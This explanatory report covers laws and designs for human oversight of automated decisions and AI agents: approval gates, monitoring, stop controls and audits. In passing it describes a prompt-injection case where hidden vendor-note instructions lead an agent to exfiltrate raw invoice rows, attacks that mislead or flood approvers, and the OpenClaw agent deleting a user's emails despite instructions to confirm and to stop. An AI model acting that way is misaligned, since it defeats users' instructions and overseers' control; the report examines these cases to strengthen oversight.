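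In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over decisions from 2018 to 2022. The fine is the largest for breaking Article 22 and is under appeal. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if low ratings persisted. It also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers about the automated decisions. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator.

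Uber disputes the facts about the human role as well as the size of the fine. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's policies include human reviews. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Under Article 22, the question is whether someone examined each driver's case before the account closed. To show that, Uber would need records of those reviews, not just a policy that provides for them.

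### The UK test of "meaningful human involvement"

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so whether the safeguards apply depends on what counts as meaningful.

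The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which uses "ADM" for automated decision-making, gives five criteria. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can really affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
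- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person must meet these criteria for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since the designer never considers the individual case. By the same reasoning, the written terms that Baum and colleagues want people to give an agent in advance wouldn't count, except where a term is so simple that applying it involves no judgement. The ICO's example is a business that decides which payment cards it accepts. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person took part in each decision.

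These criteria can conflict with the evidence on where review works. The ICO lists denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant, so suppose that all of the example agent's decisions qualify. Reviewing only the riskiest 1,000 cases leaves about 190 errors, but the other 9,000 decisions each month are still solely automated. Reviewing all 10,000 could take every decision outside the ADM rules, but it leaves 374 errors. An insurer that mainly wanted to avoid those rules would therefore choose full review, with almost twice as many errors. It would do better to keep the selective review and offer the safeguards to the other 9,000 claimants. The UK rules allow this, though for health claims the insurer would also have to meet the tighter limits on sensitive data.

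The ICO's research among employers shows how easily an organisation can misjudge whether its decisions are solely automated. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that more than 30 employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most described their recruitment tools as decision support, because managers looked at candidates' scores and selected who went forward. But *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's resulting report, concludes from the evidence that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. They could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers.

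In one ICO case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. Applicants for the same job can therefore receive different kinds of decision, and those rejected automatically have the most reason to want a human review. The ICO tells employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision on every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decision-making.

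This finding also casts doubt on surveys of how common automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using ADM in 2024. It suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. In other research it cites, 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. All these figures are self-reported, and the recruiters who wrongly believed that they were making the decisions would presumably have reported human involvement too.

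A regulator looking for rubber-stamping might start with how often reviewers agree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an early version of this approach, in which the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate a genuine assessment. Both conditions are necessary because a high agreement rate is a reason to investigate but cannot separate diligent reviewers from careless ones. A perfect reviewer would agree with 97% of the example agent's decisions, because 97% of them are correct. The reviewers who check everything agree with 96.9%, yet they miss most of the errors and add others.

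The ICO's test is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that a final version would follow in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists its AI and ADM guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account and which Mondaq does not expect to take effect until 2027. Ministers can also change the test by making regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, under section 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* for policing and Article 22D outside it.

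In October 2026, the ICO asked organisations how they manage the data protection risks of AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects an agent's degree of autonomy to be a deliberate choice, with approval thresholds proportionate to what the agent could do with personal data, and cites human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging practice. This approach fits the case for selective review better than the ADM criteria do, but an agent that makes significant decisions about people is still subject to the ADM rules.

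### California and Colorado

California defines human involvement similarly to the ICO. The state's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and according to Rijo, the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

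If nobody meets that standard, a business that uses the technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or employment, must notify people beforehand, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. A business can therefore have a person review either every case in advance or only the cases that people contest.

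California went further on dismissals in September 2026, when it banned letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban's effect depends on how much a manager must do before AI is no longer deciding alone. If the law requires little, a manager could comply by signing a list of names from an AI agent.

As first passed, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also required deployers to let people appeal adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and insurance, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is a useful model of an appeal right, but it may not reflect what Colorado requires now.

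### How the legal triggers differ

| Role of the person | Examples | What the person must be able to do | Consequence if the person is missing or ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | The provider or deployer may breach the Act, even if the system's decisions are good |
| Takes the decision outside the rules | GDPR Article 22; UK Article 22A; California's definition of human involvement | Consider the case and change the outcome before it takes effect | The decision needs a legal ground, safeguards, or notice and an opt-out, depending on the law |
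| Available on appeal | GDPR Article 22(3); UK Article 22C; Colorado's 2024 text | Look at the case again and change the outcome | The person affected loses a remedy |

A single deployment can fall under more than one row because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. An agent that decides public benefits may need human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, whether or not a person reviews each claim. If nobody reviews each claim, it may also need a lawful ground under Article 22 of the GDPR. Complying with one law doesn't ensure compliance with the other. A supervisor who watches the whole system and can stop it may fulfil the AI Act's duty, but the decisions may still need a ground under Article 22 because the supervisor hasn't considered any individual's claim.

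The triggers also give organisations different incentives. A duty encourages them to document their overseers' abilities. A rule that exempts reviewed decisions encourages them to claim that a review took place, and adding a click costs far less than paying a reviewer for 6 minutes of attention. An appeals process costs an organisation little when few people use it, so the organisation may gain from making it obscure or tiring.

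Appeals also miss some kinds of error. Claimants have good reason to contest a wrongful refusal but not an overpayment. People who don't know that a machine decided their case, or who can't face arguing with an insurer while ill, won't appeal either. Insurers can use the appeals they receive to find faults in the agent, but they can't estimate the agent's error rate from them.

Section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018* makes an unusual exception for UK police, who may withhold the normal safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect about an automated decision would prejudice an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect neither requests this review nor knows about it, so its quality depends entirely on the reviewer.

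### Green's criticism of oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and others require human input to be meaningful. Drawing on research into how people use automated advice, Green concludes that these policies expect oversight that people are mostly unable to provide. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is.

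He concludes from this that if oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, a government can justify an otherwise unacceptable algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. When the algorithm causes harm, that official takes the blame, while those who chose and built the system escape it. Requiring oversight can leave the public worse off than not requiring it, because it removes a reason to refuse the system.

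Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review that justification through a democratic process. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency. At present, an agency can adopt a system with a human reviewer and leave critics to show that the reviewer achieves nothing.

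Other scholars accept much of his evidence but draw different conclusions. Crootof and colleagues agree that the law too readily assumes that a human and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. They propose that lawmakers specify the person's purpose and regulate the human and machine as one system. Some of the roles they list, such as dignity and accountability, don't depend on catching errors. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, also treats overseers as fallible, but proposes designing institutions to account for this, just as democracies limit officials instead of relying on their virtue. His principles include collective decisions, limited mandates and a duty to give reasons.

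People may be able to oversee algorithms under some arrangements even if they fail under others. In the example agent's assumed figures, the same reviewers do harm when they check everything but help when they check only the riskiest tenth. Experiments, such as those on automation bias, would have to test whether real reviewers improve as much. Requiring human review for the sake of dignity or accountability also achieves little if the reviewer has no time to read the file.

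Green's demand for evidence still holds despite these replies, and it is strongest for laws that exempt decisions a human has reviewed. Under the UK rules, a claimant refused by a machine can demand an explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the result, but may have none of these safeguards if a human reviewer took part, even a poor one. If the reviewer merely rubber-stamped the decision, the safeguards did apply, but the claimant would have to find that out first, and the organisation holds the records. Green's alternative is harder to apply to private companies, because no public body votes on their software. A regulator could still require an insurer to show the measured rate at which its reviewers catch errors before it claims the exemption.

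### What enforcement has yet to settle

Uber was fined over accounts that, according to the regulator, computers closed without human involvement, and its appeal may depend largely on whether that is true. A harder case would involve reviewers who were trained, authorised and present but caught few errors. The ICO's red-rated candidates come close, but the ICO presented them in a report on voluntary engagement, and no penalty or court ruling tested its reasoning.

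Nobody can yet bring such a case under Article 14. When the article does apply, regulators will have to decide whether "effectively" refers to the design of the oversight or to its results. If it refers to results, they will need to choose a standard for judging them. The example agent's full review fails if it has to improve on no review at all, because it adds more errors than it removes. The same review passes if the standard is only that an overseer could have reversed each wrong decision.

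## Approving, watching and stopping an agent at work

An overseer can reverse a wrong decision only if the organisation has given them a way to do it in time. For an agent, the organisation can hold an action until someone approves it, or let the overseer watch the agent's work and stop it before the harm spreads.

### An approval gate, step by step

Suppose the example agent proposes to pay €4,200 to a claimant whose kitchen flooded. The claim is among the riskiest 1,000, so the insurer's rule requires a person to approve the payment. All figures for this agent are hypothetical.

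1. The agent proposes the payment. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, in this case the amount, the bank account and the claim number. No money has moved yet.
2. Software outside the model intercepts the tool call and matches it to a rule. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe four possible outcomes: the software allows the action, blocks it, alters it (for example by removing personal data) or sends it to a person. The rule for risky claims sends this payment to a person.
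3. The software saves the run and pauses it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers from an internet infrastructure company, shows how to do this for an expense claim. The pause can last for months because the agent doesn't have to keep running in the meantime.
4. The software finds the right person. Cheng and Cheng recommend looking up who holds the relevant role when the request arrives, so that the same workflow still works after staff change. One named claims reviewer receives the request.
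5. The reviewer sees the target, which is a bank account that someone changed two days ago. She sees the current state (the claim is open and the insurer has paid nothing), the exact change (€4,200 will leave the insurer's account) and the reason (a repair invoice, which she can open).
6. She can allow the payment, edit it or refuse it. The invoice includes €1,800 for a new oven that the policy doesn't cover, so she lowers the payment to €2,400. She also phones the claimant to confirm the new account.
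7. The software checks the edited payment against the rules again, and the run resumes with exactly that payment. If she had refused, the run would have ended, or the agent would have had to propose something else.
8. If nobody answers, a timeout applies. In Cloudflare's example, the approver gets a reminder after 4 hours, a manager gets the request after 24 hours, and the wait ends after 7 days without a payment.

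If the insurer treats silence after a timeout as consent, it has built a veto window, and a busy reviewer approves payments without reading them. Refusing the claim by default would leave the claimant with a flooded kitchen. The insurer should instead hold the money, keep the claim open and pass it to someone else.

The facts can also change during a long pause. Cloudflare's sample code validates the expense before the pause but not after it. If a colleague had paid the same claim by hand during the week, the approved payment would be a duplicate, so the software should check the current state again before releasing any money. The sample also accepts the approver's name as text from whichever program calls it. A real deployment should take the name from a login, or its records won't prove who approved the payment.

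Edits and refusals have to reach the agent in a form it can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human validation in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. A person can confirm an action, or take back control to change its details or add context. If the example agent doesn't receive the reviewer's edit, it will still promise the claimant €4,200 in its letter.

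Refusals are harder to interpret. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let people say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, the example agent might respond to a refused €4,200 payment by proposing two payments of €2,100.

### What the approver needs to see

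An approval request usually shows the agent's next step, but whether that step is harmful may depend on earlier ones. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so only someone who knows what went into the file can tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

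Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
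| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, and the difference in harmful approvals between them may have been due to chance. With both, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whose problem spanned several steps.

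The study was small and exploratory, and harmful requests are much rarer at work than they were in the study. If 3% of requests were harmful, the same rate as the example agent's wrong decisions, people using the best interface would refuse about six harmless requests for every harmful one.

Some products don't show an approver enough to understand even the next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports, 31 of which involve approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything.

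The information shown to the approver should come from the software that intercepts the action, because an agent that has followed hidden instructions may also describe its actions misleadingly. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that show approvers harmless-looking summaries or send so many requests that approvers stop paying attention. Hossain and colleagues built a system whose display never relies on the agent's own account. An approval applies only to the exact action on the screen, and if the file or recipient changes afterwards, the software must check the action again.

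### Why the rule must sit outside the prompt

The insurer could instead use the agent's prompt, the instructions the model receives, to tell it to ask before paying a risky claim. This would probably work most of the time, so the insurer might not notice the weakness until the agent paid a risky claim without asking.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. In *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, Çıtak (2026) writes that the agent lost her instruction when it condensed a long history to fit the amount of text its model can handle at once.

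An instruction in a prompt influences which actions the model proposes, but the model may misread or lose it, or follow a conflicting instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. Software outside the model that checks each call before it reaches the payment tool doesn't depend on the model following the right instruction.

The gate must also be the only route to the tool. Luo and Leon-Garcia note that all relevant access to tools, data and outside services must pass through the enforcing software. If the example agent could write directly to the payments database, it could pay a claim without going through the gate. The insurer can prevent this by letting only the gate hold the bank credentials.

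Luo and Leon-Garcia also built a prototype and ran it 150 times across three applications, using a script that approved every request in place of human reviewers. The runs show that software can pause an agent and resume it after an answer, but not whether a person would have answered correctly.

### What a 93% approval rate can't show

People who can set firm limits on an agent often prefer to decide later, and then approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and an automated reviewer decided for a second group. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or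 deleting something.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Its block rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person had approved 133. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the third did worst. It does show that letting users set limits in advance achieves little if they choose "ask" for most rules.

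Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic associates this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93% approval rate can't show whether users review requests well. If 7 in every 100 requests were harmful, users could produce that rate by refusing exactly those 7, or by approving all 7 and refusing 7 harmless ones because they had changed their minds about the task.

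An organisation shouldn't automatically remove an approval step because people keep approving the same kind of action. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approvals may indicate that an action is safe to automate. Salerno and colleagues warn that they may reflect fatigue instead, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of commands but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. This suggests that they examine plans more closely than commands. However, users can reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

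Anthropic measured that more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, where it replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures are much stronger evidence of poor review than the 93%, but they come from a company explaining why it decided to replace most of these prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Each was given only one planted command, so comparing early and late prompts also means comparing different people. Automated approvers now answer some permission prompts in place of people, although Anthropic acknowledges that its own approver still misses some harmful actions.

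### Watching and interrupting

An organisation can also let an agent act without approval while someone watches. If the example agent spread its 10,000 monthly decisions over 160 working hours, it would make about one a minute. A person needs 6 minutes to review one, so the watcher can't check every decision as it happens. They need a display that reveals unusual patterns, such as a series of payments to newly changed accounts, and a delay that gives them time to stop each payment before it goes out.

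Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise agents in real use. It draws on complete Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. The API data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't group the calls into sessions.

Experienced Claude Code users were more likely to use full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Its use rose from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

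Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges other possible causes. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have been slow to change the setting, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. The auto-approval data also covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day, so these users may have been unusual from the start.

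In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stopped Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm, so the interruption rate may reflect how people guide an agent more than how well they oversee it.

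Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and these stops increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These stops help when the model recognises that it is uncertain, but not when it makes a mistake without any sign of doubt. Anthropic cautions that Claude may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

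Across the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as an upper bound, although it notes that customers may review work later, outside the data it can see. The figures also don't show whether the person could have stopped the action.

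The sample covers one provider's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of it is software engineering. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that makes hundreds of calls to complete one job counts more heavily than an agent that makes two. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, organisations could require approval for irreversible actions without interrupting people very often.

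### Whether a watcher can intervene when it matters

Anthropic concludes from the study that effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", but doesn't require a person to approve every action. It argues that rules requiring such approval would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The objection is that people who rarely intervene may lose the awareness they need to do it well, like the operators Endsley and Kiris described. Hossain and colleagues review research consistent with this concern. People rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them, and overseeing agents that operate on-screen interfaces can narrow people's attention and add to their mental load. In another study, a display that helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence.

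Anthropic's data doesn't resolve this objection, because frequent interruptions show that some users are paying attention but not how many harmful actions went uninterrupted. Software is also an unusually favourable case, as Anthropic points out, because people can test code before they release it. An insurance reviewer who checks in after half an hour can't test a claim in the same way.

Requiring approval for every action wouldn't solve the awareness problem, though. The testers who had answered 50 or more prompts were clicking constantly, yet about 95% of them approved a dangerous command. Irreversible actions still need a person's approval first. Anthropic's standard is sensible, but organisations still need to show that their watchers meet it, for example by measuring how often and how quickly the watchers stop a planted harmful action.

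### Escalation

Escalation passes a case from the agent, or from one reviewer, to someone with more authority or expertise. In the flood claim, the reviewer could send the changed bank account to a fraud specialist if she couldn't reach the claimant. Cheng and Cheng's system lets an approver defer a decision as well as approve or reject, so a reviewer who isn't sure doesn't have to guess.

Some triggers should work even if the agent doesn't recognise a problem. Claude Code's automatic mode stops the agent and turns to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's March post. If the agent has no interface for asking someone, the run ends. Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype limits a run's time, cost and number of tool calls. An insurer could escalate when the example agent pays an unusual number of claims in an hour, even if each payment looks normal.

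An escalation needs a person who is ultimately responsible and a default action for when nobody responds. If the fraud specialist is on holiday and the manager doesn't answer, the software must still hold the payment, and someone must still be responsible for the claim. The next person should also receive the evidence and the reviewer's question, or they will spend their first few minutes repeating her work.

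### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping an agent prevents its next action but doesn't necessarily undo or complete the current one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions a safe state, which for the example agent depends on how far the payment has gone.

If the bank hasn't received the payment instruction, the software can cancel it. If the bank has confirmed the payment, stopping the agent won't bring the money back, so a person has to ask for its return. If someone stops the agent after the software sends the instruction but before the bank replies, sending it again might pay the claimant twice, and marking it as cancelled might leave a false record. The software should instead mark the payment as unconfirmed, block any repeat, and give a named person the reference number to check with the bank.

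If the agent had already marked an unpaid claim as paid and queued a letter to the claimant, the stop procedure must correct the record and hold the letter. Otherwise, a colleague might close the claim before any money arrives. The procedure must also reroute claims the agent hasn't started, because claimants still need decisions while it is off.

The stop control must work without the agent's cooperation, because a message asking the agent to stop is just another instruction to the model. Yan notes that OpenClaw continued after Yue told it to stop, and that Yue regained control only at the computer. The example agent's overseer should have a control, usable from wherever they work, that ends the process and withdraws the agent's access to the payment system.

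The stop control must also reach any agents the first agent started and any scheduled tasks that would restart it. Staff should practise using it while a test payment is in progress, then check that no other money has moved.

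## Auditing an AI system for compliance

An auditor checks whether the system and its records met the requirements, usually after claims have been paid. Unlike an overseer, who can change the outcome for a claimant by holding a payment, the auditor does not change the decision. If the example agent paid some risky claims without the approval that the insurer's rules require, the auditor reports this, and the insurer has to trace the payments and fix the approval step.

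An auditor who starts correcting individual claims becomes part of the process, so someone else then has to check her corrections. If she discovers ongoing harm, she should tell the overseer at once instead of waiting for her report, but leave the overseer to stop it.

### Criteria, scope and independence

An audit begins with criteria, the requirements that the auditor will compare with what happened. They can come from a law, a contract, a technical standard or the organisation's own rules. Many are too vague to test as written, such as a requirement that reviewers "effectively oversee" the example agent. The auditor and the insurer might instead agree that a trained reviewer must approve each payment among the riskiest 1,000 claims before it is sent, and that no payment may reach the bank by another route. They can then agree in advance which records would prove a failure. They should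 also agree in advance how many failures are tolerable, because the insurer will be tempted to call any number acceptable once the results are in.

The scope sets which versions, dates, decisions and people the audit covers. For the example agent, it should include the model, the payment tool and the risk ranking, which determines what the reviewers see. If the insurer replaces the model in June, an audit of May's decisions is weak evidence about decisions made in July.

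An internal audit department can be independent enough for the insurer's own purposes if it reports to the board rather than the claims manager, but regulators and claimants have more reason to trust an outsider. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which governs audits of automated hiring tools, disqualifies auditors who have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who have a financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

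### Gathering evidence

The law may give the auditor little help in deciding what to examine. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York City's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. To check that a person approves every risky payment, an auditor of the example agent could use five kinds of evidence:

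- Documents, such as the approval policy and training records, establish what the insurer intended. They are weak evidence of what its staff did.
- Logs allow the auditor to check that an approval precedes each payment. Because the insurer's own software writes them, she should compare them with the bank's statements.
- Interviews can bring out practices that leave no trace in a log, such as two reviewers sharing one login. Staff may describe the official procedure instead of the real one, so the auditor should talk to them without their manager and test what they tell her.
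- Repeated decisions come from an experienced claims handler, who decides the case again without seeing the agent's answer or the reviewer's. The handler should have only the information that was in the file at the time.
- Direct tests involve using the system. In a copy of it, the auditor submits a claim that should go to a reviewer, refuses the payment and checks that no money would move. She also tries to pay a claim without going through the gate.

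Software can answer some audit questions by checking every record. For example, it can match all of a month's payments with approval records and list every payment that lacks one. The auditor needs to sample when only a person can judge the answer, such as whether the agent was right to refuse a claim.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose the auditor has a claims handler repeat 25 of the example agent's decisions, chosen at random from the month's 10,000, and the handler finds no errors. An agent that is wrong 3% of the time would still pass this test about 47% of the time. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ, and 0.97²⁵ is about 0.47. At a 3% error rate, the auditor would need 99 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

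If the chance of finding no errors is set at 5%, solving the same formula for the error rate p gives about 3/n. An auditor who finds no errors in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The table also gives the range of error rates for samples that contain errors, and the time needed at 6 minutes a decision.

| Decisions checked | Errors found | Error rate, with 95% confidence | Hours of work |
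|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | Below about 12% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | Below about 3% | 10 |
| 300 | 0 | Below about 1% | 30 |
| 100 | 3 | About 0.6% to 8.5% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 30 | About 2.0% to 4.3% | 100 |

The auditor finds 3 errors in a sample of 100 decisions. Her best estimate of the agent's error rate is exactly right, but the sample is too small for her to tell the insurer whether the agent makes 60 mistakes a month or 850. A fairly precise estimate takes as many hours as the insurer spends reviewing its riskiest 1,000 claims.

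An auditor can find more errors with the same effort by concentrating on risky claims. If the error rate is 18% among the riskiest 1,000 of a month's 10,000 claims and 1.3% among the other 9,000, she should expect to find about 9 errors in a sample of 50 risky claims and fewer than 1 in a sample of 50 others. To estimate the overall error rate, she has to weight each group's rate by its share of the caseload, which gives 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 1.3%, or about 3%. If she divided the total errors by 100 instead, she would report nearly 10%. The 9,000 ordinary claims, which no reviewer looks at, contain about 120 errors, but her sample of 50 would show none about half the time.

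These calculations are invalid if the insurer picks the files. The auditor must draw the sample herself from a complete list of claims, including those that stalled or that claimants withdrew.

### Auditing the overseers

The auditor also has to find out whether the human reviewers could do their job and whether they did it. She can start with their training, but an attendance list shows only that they attended. She will learn more by asking them which claims the agent tends to get wrong and having them show how they would reverse a refusal.

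To check whether reviewers had enough time, an auditor can compare their workload with the 6 minutes that a review takes. A reviewer who closed 30 files in an hour spent an average of 2 minutes on each, which is too little. A file that stayed open for 6 minutes is weaker evidence of a proper review, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

An auditor should look at how often each reviewer rejected or changed a decision. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors among the riskiest 1,000 claims, and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions, would intervene in about 14% of cases. The chance of that reviewer approving 50 risky claims in a row is about 1 in 2,000, so a run like that needs an explanation. On ordinary claims, where errors are rare, the same reviewer would approve 50 in a row nearly a quarter of the time. An auditor who used the same threshold for both kinds of claims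 would accuse some careful reviewers or miss some careless ones.

Auditors also need to check refusals. If managers reversed most of them, the reviewers had little real authority, regardless of their job descriptions. A normal override rate doesn't show that reviewers refused the right claims.

To estimate what share of the agent's errors the reviewers catch, the auditor needs someone to decide a sample of claims again. If a claims handler does this for 100 of the risky claims, about 18 should be ones the agent got wrong. Suppose the reviewers caught 13 of these, or 72%. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 47% to 90%, so the auditor can rule out reviewers who notice almost nothing but can't distinguish mediocre ones from excellent ones. Planted errors would give her more mistakes to count for the same effort.

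### Findings, correction and follow-up

A useful audit finding includes the requirement, what happened instead, how often, why, and what effect it had. Suppose the auditor compares a month's payments with the approvals and finds four risky payments that went out before anyone approved them. Each approval request had timed out, and the software had treated the lack of an answer as consent. The summary "Approval controls need strengthening" would be accurate but too vague for the insurer to act on.

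The insurer has to deal with the four payments, search earlier months for others, and change the software so that it holds a payment after a timeout. Telling reviewers to answer faster would not fix the fault. The auditor can reject an inadequate repair, but she shouldn't design repairs herself, because she would then be checking her own work at the next audit. Every repair needs an owner and a deadline. If the insurer decides not to fix a fault, a named executive should record that decision and the reason.

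At follow-up, the auditor lets a test request time out and then matches another month's payments. If the fault was in the agent's judgment, she needs a new sample much larger than 25. If the same finding recurs after a supposed repair, she should report it to the board, which can suspend the agent.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent audit of software that helps employers choose among candidates for jobs or promotions. The auditor must measure how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

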